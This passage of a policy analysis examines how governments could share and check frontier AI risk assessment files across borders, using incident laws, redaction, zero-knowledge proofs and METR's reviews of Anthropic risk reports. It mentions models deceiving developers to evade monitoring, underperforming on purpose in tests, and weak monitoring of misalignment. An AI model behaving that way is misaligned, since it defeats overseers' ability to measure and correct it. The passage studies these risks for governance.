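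The Code requires developers to submit an initial report within two days if a model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights. The deadline is ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Developers must later add an analysis of the causes and any relevant pattern of near misses.

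California gives developers fifteen days to report most incidents, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. But these laws define an incident much more narrowly. Theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Developers must also report if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable American model, the developer would therefore not have to report it under these provisions until somebody was hurt. The British test in which Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations would probably not have qualified either, since nobody reported any injuries.

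In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. The Illinois law lets officials forward reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but mentions no foreign government. New York's office can choose to send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". That phrase could include a foreign ministry, although the legislators probably had American agencies in mind.

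### Who accepted the remaining risk

The file should state how much risk the developer believes remains after its safeguards, which risk limit it used, and who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Without this, a receiving state cannot tell whether the home government approved the risk or just did not stop the company. The Model Report must contain a detailed justification, including safety margins, and explain how the developer decided to proceed.

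The definitions of risk would still leave gaps for other countries. The European definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, so a Model Report could properly leave out an attack that harmed only Kenyan banks. The American definition has no geographical limit, but it covers only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that caused $900 million in damage would be a national emergency in a small country but would fall below the damage threshold.

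A developer also can't show that a risk is below its limit if it never set one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But a foreign reader has only the documents, and phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has met its commitments.

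The Illinois audit will help a little, because the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority, and may see unredacted material. But the audit checks compliance with the law, not whether the model is safe, so a company with a vague framework could pass. The developer must publish the report with redactions, and may also redact the copies it gives to state officials.

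### Who disagreed

The file would have to include any serious objections from staff, outside testers and the home state's institute, and how the developer answered them. If it contained only the final decision, the reader could not tell a narrow, disputed decision from a unanimous one, and might not learn that the developer's own safety team had opposed the release.

The Code comes closest to requiring this. Developers must attach available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication of their findings. If no outside evaluator took part, the developer must explain why the Code allowed this. In the American transparency reports, developers have to state only the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank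 CSIS, legislators in both California and New York considered stricter requirements for outside evaluation and then dropped them.

None of these rules requires the developer to report objections by its own staff. A reasonable argument against reporting them is that employees may stop putting objections in writing if they expect foreign officials to read them. A short, unsigned summary of the main disagreements would probably avoid most of this problem.

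### When the assessment stops being valid

The last item is a list of changes that would require a new assessment. Without this list, a ministry doesn't know how long it can rely on the file. The Code requires the developer to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, and to update the report if one of them occurs. Other triggers include new tools, more computing power per answer, a serious incident, and better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

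Under the American laws, a "substantially modified" model needs a new transparency report. The large developer decides what counts as substantial, but must explain in its framework how it decides.

### What is public, what is confidential and what is missing

The table compares these rules with the system cards and risk reports that leading developers publish. Information in the American column is public unless the table marks it confidential.

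| Item | What the EU's AI Office receives | What the three American laws require | What system cards and risk reports add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | All versions and their differences | Release date, languages, types of output | Comparisons with earlier models |
| Release and internal use | Past and expected use, including in AI development | Intended uses and restrictions; confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Some discussion of internal use |
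| Capability results | All relevant results, with methods and samples | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Many results, with uneven detail on methods |
| Safeguards | Every safeguard and its limitations | General approach | Some results of attacks on safeguards |
| Security of the weights | Security goal and measures | General approach for unreleased weights | An outline |
| Incidents | Reports within 2 to 15 days | Confidential reports, usually within 72 hours or 15 days | Accounts of some incidents |
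| Remaining risk and who accepted it | Detailed justification and account of the decision | Summary of the assessment; in Illinois, an audit of internal controls | An overall rating or argument |
| Dissenting views | Available outside reports | Extent of outside involvement; in Illinois, the auditor's findings | Occasional outside reviews |
| Triggers for a new assessment | Conditions, updates and a six-month limit | Criteria in the framework | Some regular updates |

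Most of the information a foreign specialist would want is in the European column, and the public can't read it. Signatories have to publish a summarised Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The document by Samwald and colleagues gives governments outside the EU no right to see the rest.

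No rule in the table requires an assessment of how exposed a particular foreign country is. A home state would have to add to the file the assumptions about defences, languages and likely targets, because readers abroad need to check them. The Espoo Convention's duty to disclose assumptions is a precedent.

### What developers promise to tell governments

A few developers have also made promises. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* names three kinds of information it could share with governments: facts about the model, evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk. These would make a good start on a file. But ConductAtlas' summary of the policy, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, calls the commitment "qualified". It applies when Google DeepMind itself assesses that a model presents an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and the recipients are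 "appropriate" authorities.

The most important word is "unmitigated", because the company has promised nothing if it believes that its safeguards work, however dangerous the model would be without them. A receiving state would still want to hear about such a model, since safeguards can fail. The promise would also do little for a foreign government that the company did not consider an appropriate authority. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk criticises the policy more generally for relying on internal judgement and leaving the company with little accountability to outsiders.

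OpenAI's policy appears weaker on this point, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) cover more companies, but the only governments they mention are the companies' own. A home state could use these promises to request information, but it would need a law to be sure of getting it.

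### A minimal, a middle and a full file

How much information the home state has to send depends on what the receiving state wants to use it for. Suppose a new model can break into the old control software that many water companies use, and forty of those companies are in the receiving state.

A *minimal file* could fit on two pages. It would contain the model's name and version, its release date, who can use it, a rating for each main danger, any serious incidents and a contact. The ministry would know from a "critical" rating for cyberattacks that it had a problem and could ask questions, but it would not know that water companies were at risk. It also could not rely on a "low" rating, because it could not check it. The reports that American developers publish already contain some of this information, but not the confidential incident reports.

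A *middle file* would add the main test results and their conditions, which kinds of systems the model can attack, the safeguards and their known weaknesses, how well the weights are secured, and what would trigger a new assessment. The ministry could then tell its water companies to disconnect or update the old software, starting with the largest companies. It would not need to know exactly how the model breaks in, so the home state could leave out the most dangerous details. The file should arrive before the release, since updating forty control systems may take months. The Code, by contrast, lets the AI Office allow a developer to deliver the Model Report up to fifteen business days late if the developer promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for accepting the risk. That version need not include the test results, so the office could have the developer's conclusion for three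 weeks without most of the evidence.

A middle file would not let the ministry properly dispute a claim that the risk was acceptable. It would need a *full file*, containing the complete safety case, the detailed data and transcripts, the records of attacks on the safeguards, the risk estimate with its assumptions, the outside reports and the dissenting views. The ministry's specialists might find that the developer had assumed every water company used modern software, or that the model's few successes were all against the type used in their own country. They could then recalculate the risk and tell the home state exactly which step they rejected. Without access to the model, they still could not check some things, such as whether it had underperformed on purpose.

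For most receiving states, the middle file is probably the best one to ask for first. It supports the decisions that a government can make alone, while an objection succeeds only if the home state is willing to listen. But the full file would require limited extra work from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already have to write most of it for the EU because they signed the Code.

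## How could the file be shared without leaking secrets?

A full file on a model that can break into water companies would help a ministry protect them, but it would also help a criminal who got hold of it. The home state therefore has to decide which parts to send, who may read them and in what form.

### Commercial, hazardous and national secrets

A commercial secret is something a competitor could use, such as a training method or an ability the developer has not announced. If a file shows that an unreleased model can finish a month-long software project alone, rivals who read it learn that such a model is possible and that they will soon have to compete with it.

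A hazardous secret is a detail that would help an attacker. For example, a transcript in which a model finds and exploits a flaw in a water company's control software is excellent evidence that the model is dangerous, but an attacker could also follow it to exploit the same flaw.

National secrets concern what a state knows or can do. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of estimating how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure. A good estimate requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would show to a rival. The receiving state can also reveal secrets through its questions. If Kenya asks whether a model can attack a particular make of control system, the home state can guess that Kenyan water companies use it.

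The secrets in the file stay sensitive for different lengths of time. An unannounced ability stops being secret when the developer releases the model, and a software flaw becomes much less dangerous once everyone has patched it. An intelligence agency's capabilities may stay sensitive for decades. A home state could therefore delay sending some parts of the file rather than withhold them permanently, though late evidence is of little use for a warning.

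### Why the best evidence is the hardest to send

Sceptical readers are most easily convinced by evidence they can reproduce, but anything that lets them reproduce a dangerous result also lets them use it.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other was a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to check because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could watch it recover secret keys. The AES result was harder to check because it only made an attack faster. Even a computer-checked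 proof of such a result needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

Anthropic could describe both attacks openly because neither affected any system in use. If banks had been relying on HAWK, the code could have been used to attack them, and a government that wanted to convince others of the danger would have had to use weaker evidence.

The same problem affects an assessment file. A rating of "critical" is fairly safe to publish but proves nothing. Scores for each task are more convincing, but an attacker could use them to choose targets. Records of elicitation are probably the hardest part to share, because they can contain all three kinds of secret. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks. It is useful in testing, and some developers have since built it into their products.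 A record of how testers got the most out of a model could similarly help a competitor improve its own model or a thief get more out of a stolen one. If an intelligence agency ran the tests, the record would also reveal some of its methods.

### Thurnherr's three tiers

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) contains the most complete published scheme for deciding what to share. She wrote it for the British and American institutes, which had better access to developers than the rest of the international network.

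The scheme begins by asking whether sharing would do any good, for example by building trust, helping other institutes work better or bringing countries closer to agreement. If so, the institute applies two tests:

- Could the information include something sensitive or proprietary?
- Could sharing it advance research into AI capabilities, or increase national security risks if it leaked?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the network. If either answer is yes, the institute withholds the information for now, though it might tell a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case. Thurnherr applied the tests to fourteen types of information.

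| Tier | What she puts in it |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Evaluation standards; risk management standards; testing software; definitions of an AI incident; lessons about running an institute |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Risk estimates and capability forecasts; results from before release, if shared after it; results from after release; detailed evaluation methods; preliminary research |
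| "High Trust": withhold from the network by default | Results from before release, if shared before it; access to unreleased models; weights and other proprietary information; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Risk estimates are in the middle tier because a criminal who learns that a model would be good for a particular crime has a reason to steal it. Test results change tier on the day the model is released. Before then, a leak could help a competitor or a rival state, and the developer might stop cooperating with an institute that had passed on the results. After release, these dangers are smaller but still depend on how much detail the institute shares.

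This timing is a serious problem for an international assessment, because the water ministry needs the results before the release, when Thurnherr would withhold them. Her scheme would let the home state send early its testing standards and perhaps a risk estimate, so the ministry would know how the testers worked but not what they found.

Thurnherr's caution about leaks is reasonable. Suppose each government that receives a file has a 2% chance of leaking it within a year, independently of the others. With four recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% (1 − 0.98^4). With 190, it is about 98%. But her scheme does not weigh that risk against what the recipient could lose without the information. A single yes is enough to withhold it, whether the other country faces a minor nuisance or the loss of its power supply. She was asking what would serve Britain and the United States,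 so this limits how far others can use her answer more than it shows a mistake. She also wanted later researchers to divide her categories more finely, since results on one topic may be much more sensitive than results on another.

### What has changed since 2025

Thurnherr expected her scheme to need frequent adaptation, and several of the conditions behind it have changed, especially who holds the most sensitive information. The network's members have mostly exchanged testing practices and tools, which belong in her first tier, so in that respect they have acted much as she advised.

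She treated Britain as a source of findings for other countries, but the dispute over British access in September 2026 showed that Britain can also be left waiting for information. In the United States, an intelligence agency now has a large part in the testing. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, much of the best American evidence now belongs to an agency that normally shares only with close allies, if at all. Findings that would once have been commercial secrets may become national secrets as soon as the NSA works on them.

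One of her reasons for caution is now weaker in Europe. She feared that companies would withhold information from an institute that shared too much, unless the law required them to provide it. The EU's AI Office, whose parent body belongs to the network, now has legal powers over developers that sell in Europe. A company could still resent the office for passing on a finding, but it could not simply stop reporting.

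### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues, who include Thurnherr, looked at a harder case, in which the two sides distrust each other. They considered joint research on AI safety between states such as the United States and China, and named four risks:

- The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, because methods that make a model safer often make it more useful too.
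- It could help the rival more than the state that is ahead.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

Two areas of cooperation have been judged less challenging than the others: research on ways to verify claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an incident. Protocols are easier because they mostly record what both sides already know. Testing and shared infrastructure looked harder. Tests of whether a model invents facts or shows bias would reveal little, but tests of its ability to attack computers or help with weapons involve national secrets. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets a state that wants that ability measure its progress.

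These judgements concern research, not the exchange of findings, and they rest on reasoning rather than data. Still, they suggest that rivals such as the United States and China could agree on the headings of an assessment file, and on how to check an entry, long before either country completed a file.

States have limited what they reveal in this way before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew over one another's territory with certified cameras and other sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew beforehand how much the others would see. An AI version might let testers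 report whether a model had passed an agreed threshold for hacking, but not its score on each task.

### Redaction and a public summary

The simplest method is to remove the secret parts and send the rest. Redaction can protect any kind of secret, takes little effort and works for any number of readers. Developers already redact their public risk reports. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it publicly announced Astra's "critical" rating but at first let only trusted testers use the model's strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

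The reader of a redacted file sees only what the sender chose to leave in. A home state could reduce this problem by marking each cut with its length, the kind of secret and when it expects to lift the restriction. A ministry that saw "four pages removed, attacks on industrial control systems, until repairs are complete" would at least know what to ask about. But the labels can also leak information, since a criminal who read the same line would learn that such attacks exist.

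### Reading rooms and cleared reviewers

In a reading room, foreign specialists study the full file under supervision and leave without copies. This protects against mass copying and makes leaks easier to trace. Foreign experts worked under a comparable arrangement when they spent two weeks studying Boeing's compliance documents after the 737 MAX crashes.

A reading room limits the visitor's time and tools. An evaluation of an AI agent can produce thousands of long transcripts, too many to read in two weeks and hard to search without the visitor's own software. Random checks would help. Suppose the file describes 1,000 transcripts and a tenth of the descriptions are misleading. A visitor who picks 20 transcripts at random and reads them in full has about an 88% chance of finding at least one misleading description (1 − 0.9^20). The visitor has to pick them, since a developer could choose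 20 with accurate descriptions. Visitors can also remember what they read, so a reading room suits long technical records better than a dangerous idea that fits in a sentence.

Security-cleared reviewers can receive material in their own country, through channels that intelligence agencies already use. States usually protect national secrets this way, because a reviewer who leaks them can go to prison. But states generally accept one another's clearances only where they already trust each other. A reviewer who learns that a certain valve controller is vulnerable may also be unable to tell the engineer who runs it in her own country, and her minister has to take her advice without seeing the reasons. A small country may also have nobody with both a clearance and the knowledge to test an AI model.

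### A third party that reports only conclusions

Two states that don't trust each other may both trust a panel of outside experts. The panel could read the whole file and tell the receiving state only whether the evidence supports the safety case. This protects commercial and hazardous secrets well if the panel is small and its computers are secure. It is less suitable for national secrets, which governments rarely show to outsiders.

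Developers have used parts of this method. METR and Apollo Research have reviewed Anthropic's models or reports. In late November 2026, Anthropic published a further result, a theoretical attack on the lattice cryptography that is meant to replace some of today's encryption. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that Anthropic first showed the work to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a body of outside cryptographers. Everyone could read the research soon afterwards, so nobody had to rely on the reviewers for long. An international panel would need much more trust, because its readers might never see the evidence.

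The receiving state also loses the ability to apply the file to its own circumstances. A panel might correctly find that the model poses little risk to modern water systems without knowing that Kenya's are old. The state could send the panel questions, such as whether the model succeeded against a certain type of controller. The two sides would need to limit the number of questions, because the combined answers could reveal secrets. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish between about a million possibilities (2^20).

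Each side would want a say in who sits on the panel. If the developer pays the experts and can refuse to hire them again, a foreign government has good reason to discount their verdict.

### Tests on the home state's machines

The receiving state could also write its own test and have the home state run it on computers the home state controls. The model's weights would stay in the home state, and the receiving state would learn what it wanted to know. British tests of unreleased American models come close to this, except that the British ran the tests themselves.

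The competitors OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in the summer of 2025. They ran safety tests on each other's models to find problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The models were already public, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased ability. The exercise shows that rivals can find such tests worthwhile, but it is weak evidence about whether they would allow them on unreleased models.

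The receiving state also reveals some secrets of its own, because its questions show what it fears. Secure testing environments that keep the test data private could reduce this problem, and Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with them. They also warn that joint testing can require special access to the model and the testing systems, and that a hostile partner could compromise either.

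The harder problem is verifying which model was tested. A home state could run the questions on a weaker version and report the low score. The receiving state could detect this later by running the same questions on the released model. If the reported score was 12% and the released model scored 45% with the same settings and safeguards, the difference would need an explanation. This check would come too late to prevent harm from that model, but a home state that expected it would be less tempted to cheat.

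### Proving a result without revealing the model

Cryptography offers a way to check which model took the test before the release. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, one side convinces the other that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI test, it could work as follows:

1. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights and sends it to the receiving state. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the weights from it.
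2. The two sides agree on the questions and the scoring.
3. The developer runs the test and produces a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint got that score.
4. The receiving state checks the proof on its own computer, without ever seeing the weights.

Bucknall and colleagues list such "verifiable audits" as a promising subject for joint research, and IDAIS wanted governments to fund similar work. Researchers have experimented with zero-knowledge proofs for training and running models, but producing a proof takes far more computing power than running the model itself. A frontier model that works on a task for hours would therefore need a very large amount of computing power to produce one.

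Special hardware may be cheaper. A secure chip can sign a record of which program it ran on which model, and the receiving state can check the signature. That state then has to trust the chip's maker and be confident that nobody has tampered with the chip. Bucknall and colleagues describe such proposals as nascent. They also worry that a state that helped develop the method could hide a flaw in it and later pretend to comply, so they suggest developing it openly and paying people to find mistakes.

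Neither method shows whether the test was any good. If the testers wrote poor prompts, or the model held back on purpose, the proof would correctly confirm the model's score, but the score would be meaningless. The receiving state would still need the elicitation records, which are what the developer least wants to send. It would also need evidence that the fingerprinted model is the one customers will use.

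### Different readers for different parts

No single method suits the whole file, but a home state could choose one for each part.

| Part of the file | Main kind of secret | How another state could still check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on each task | Hazardous; also commercial before release | A summary by type of target, with a panel reading the rest |
| Elicitation records | Commercial and hazardous | A reading room, with transcripts that the visitor picks at random |
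| Attacks on the safeguards | Hazardous until repaired | The number, length and success rate at once; the methods after the repair |
| Security of the weights | Commercial and hazardous | An inspection by a third party, which reports the level reached |
| Assumptions about foreign defences | National, for the receiving state | The home state sends its assumptions, and the receiving state compares them with its own data at home |

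This would probably be enough for the water ministry to start repairs. The last row is the easiest to implement, because the receiving state does not have to disclose its weaknesses. The elicitation records would cause the most argument.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Governments used several of these methods when AI models helped find weaknesses in encryption. VandeHei reports that since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the US testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

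On 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The three bodies did not name the companies or the systems, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Matishak and Martin quote the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can, which may be why it wanted operators to hurry. Even so, an outsider could not tell how urgent the matter was.

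Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the finding the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

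The companies identified themselves two days later. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly reported them to the US government, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they would move their systems to the newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

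The disclosure is good evidence that close allies can exchange a very sensitive finding about AI and keep the details secret. Britain had lost access to some new American models only weeks earlier, but the channel between the two countries' intelligence services still worked. These services have cooperated for decades, along with those of Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) reports that officials from all five countries jointly warned in June 2026 that advanced AI would greatly strengthen hackers. An AI exchange that began among them could build on existing trust.

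The British confirmation gave other countries some reassurance, because a second government had staked its reputation on the finding, which made an American exaggeration less likely. However, outsiders could not tell whether British mathematicians had checked the argument themselves or had relied on the NSA. Some discoveries can be proved without revealing the method. If someone claims to be able to forge a certain type of digital signature, a doubter can create a new key, keep the secret half and ask for a signature on a message of the doubter's choice. A valid signature proves the claim. This test works only for a complete attack that is practical to run, which the companies apparently did not have, so a doubter would have had to read the mathematics.

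A bank regulator in Nairobi with only the public statements would have found it hard to set a deadline. The companies were hurrying to finish by mid-2027, while the NCSC, which knew more than the public, kept its existing date of 2030 for the most important systems. The regulator could still act, because whatever the details, the remedy was to switch to the newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Few dangers from AI have a ready-made remedy like this. If a model could help someone make a particular pathogen, a health ministry would need to know which pathogen before it could stock the right tests or drugs.

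As far as the public knows, the Americans passed on a mathematical finding, not an assessment of a model. The finding stays true regardless of who checks it or how the model later behaves. A safety case depends on many judgements about testing, safeguards and users, so an ally would need far more material to confirm one.

Secrecy may also have gained the governments less time than they hoped. Two companies had found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third laboratory could too, and according to the joint statement, American labs are not the only ones. Once a rival has found a weakness, keeping it secret mainly leaves the potential victims uninformed.

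## Could receiving states judge what they were sent?

However the home state protects its secrets, someone in the receiving state has to read the file and decide whether to believe it. The closest documented case is the review of several Anthropic risk reports by METR, an evaluation group. METR's staff had more access than most foreign officials could expect but still could not confirm much of what the company argued.

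### What METR made of Anthropic's file

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on aims nobody intended. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They were therefore in much the same position as a government that receives a complete written file but no access to the model.

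In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its argument that the risk is low on eight main claims. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that its tests have probably not missed severe misalignment, that its safeguards would probably limit the harm, and that it has considered the right threats. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

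A foreign ministry could easily misread this verdict. "METR agrees that the risk is low" is accurate, but METR agrees only while the models stay limited, and they are improving quickly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

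The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A receiving state with only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence it read was true. The main danger of a redacted file is that a reader who knows something is missing still can't tell whether the missing part would make the model look safer or more dangerous.

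Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. That is reassuring about this review but less so about reviews in general, because the public might never hear of one that a company had vetoed.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A state that receives a file before the model is released would not have that kind of evidence.

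Two months later METR was harsher about another report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

METR can form its own view when a company's argument is weak, because it has other evidence. For the March review, METR drew on its own measurements of several Claude models, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. A ministry reading its first file would have no comparable evidence, so when the argument was weak, it would often have to conclude that it didn't know whether the company was right.

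In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR had much better access this time. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of that section said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A receiving state that read only the public version would have learned that Anthropic put the factor below two,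 but not how close to two the estimate was. A file should therefore give the number and its uncertainty whenever a result falls near a threshold.

In METR's separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". An international exchange could usefully give reviewers the same right, since a reviewer who is not allowed to mention a redaction can unintentionally mislead people who trust the review.

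### How much work a review takes

METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 person-weeks of work on one question about one company.

If five developers each produced a new file every three months, and each file covered three dangers, a receiving state would have 60 reviews to do a year. If each review took as much work as METR's assessment (27.5 weeks), the state would need about 37 specialists, each working 45 weeks a year. Lighter reviews would need fewer people, but the state would still have to find experts in biology, computer security and AI training, many of whom could earn more at the companies they would be checking.

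The organisations that do this work well have a lot of money. METR reports in its *Updates* that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The British government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. A small country could hardly justify spending that much to study other countries' products.

Money does not guarantee access to models, either. METR assessed Anthropic's progress from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. A state needs little computing power to review documents, but it would need a lot to repeat long tests of AI agents, as well as permission to use the model.

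The international network of institutes covers 35 of the UN's 193 member states, counting every EU country. Membership is only a rough guide to testing capacity, because some members have very few testers and some non-members have their own.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with contributors from several continents, compares 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Sharing risk information across borders was another evident gap.

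The study is an imperfect guide to which countries could understand an assessment file. It measures published arrangements, so a country could do well by founding an institute even if none of its staff could follow a safety case. A country whose best specialists work for an intelligence agency might do worse than its expertise warrants. The World Internet Conference also warns against treating the sample as a ranking. Still, countries without any institute are unlikely to be better at evaluation than the 24 in the sample.

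Hiring more specialists would not solve everything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. She writes that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. On that danger, even a well-staffed ministry would mostly be comparing its own judgement with the developer's.

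### Whether a good objection changes anything

If a receiving state did find a serious fault, the developer might ignore it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for evidence of this. They collected 1,120 separate findings from 449 reports on frontier models published since March 2023 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations.

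Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a credible safety hazard under developers' own policies. The researchers classed 179 as significant risks and found no public record of a specific and proportionate company response to 154 of those (86%). To count, a response had to be concrete, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

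The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on. A company may repair a weakness quietly, especially if an announcement would help attackers, or fix it in the next round of training without crediting anyone, and either would count as no response. But a foreign government would usually have no more information than these researchers had. If Kenya objected to a weak safeguard and heard nothing back, it would not know whether to keep warning its banks.

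The simplest improvement would be to require the home state to reply to each serious objection within a fixed time, stating what the developer had changed, or why it had changed nothing, and how the objector could check. The developer would not have to agree with the objection, but any failure to reply would be on record. Casper and colleagues similarly recommend formal rules for response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of food, drugs, energy and finance.

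### Could AI do the reading?

A small country could in principle give the file to an AI model, which would read it faster than any ministry's staff and cost far less than 37 specialists. Anthropic's August report already includes something similar, a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. Outsiders should give that review little weight because Claude is assessing its own developer's argument, but using AI to read these files deserves more serious consideration.

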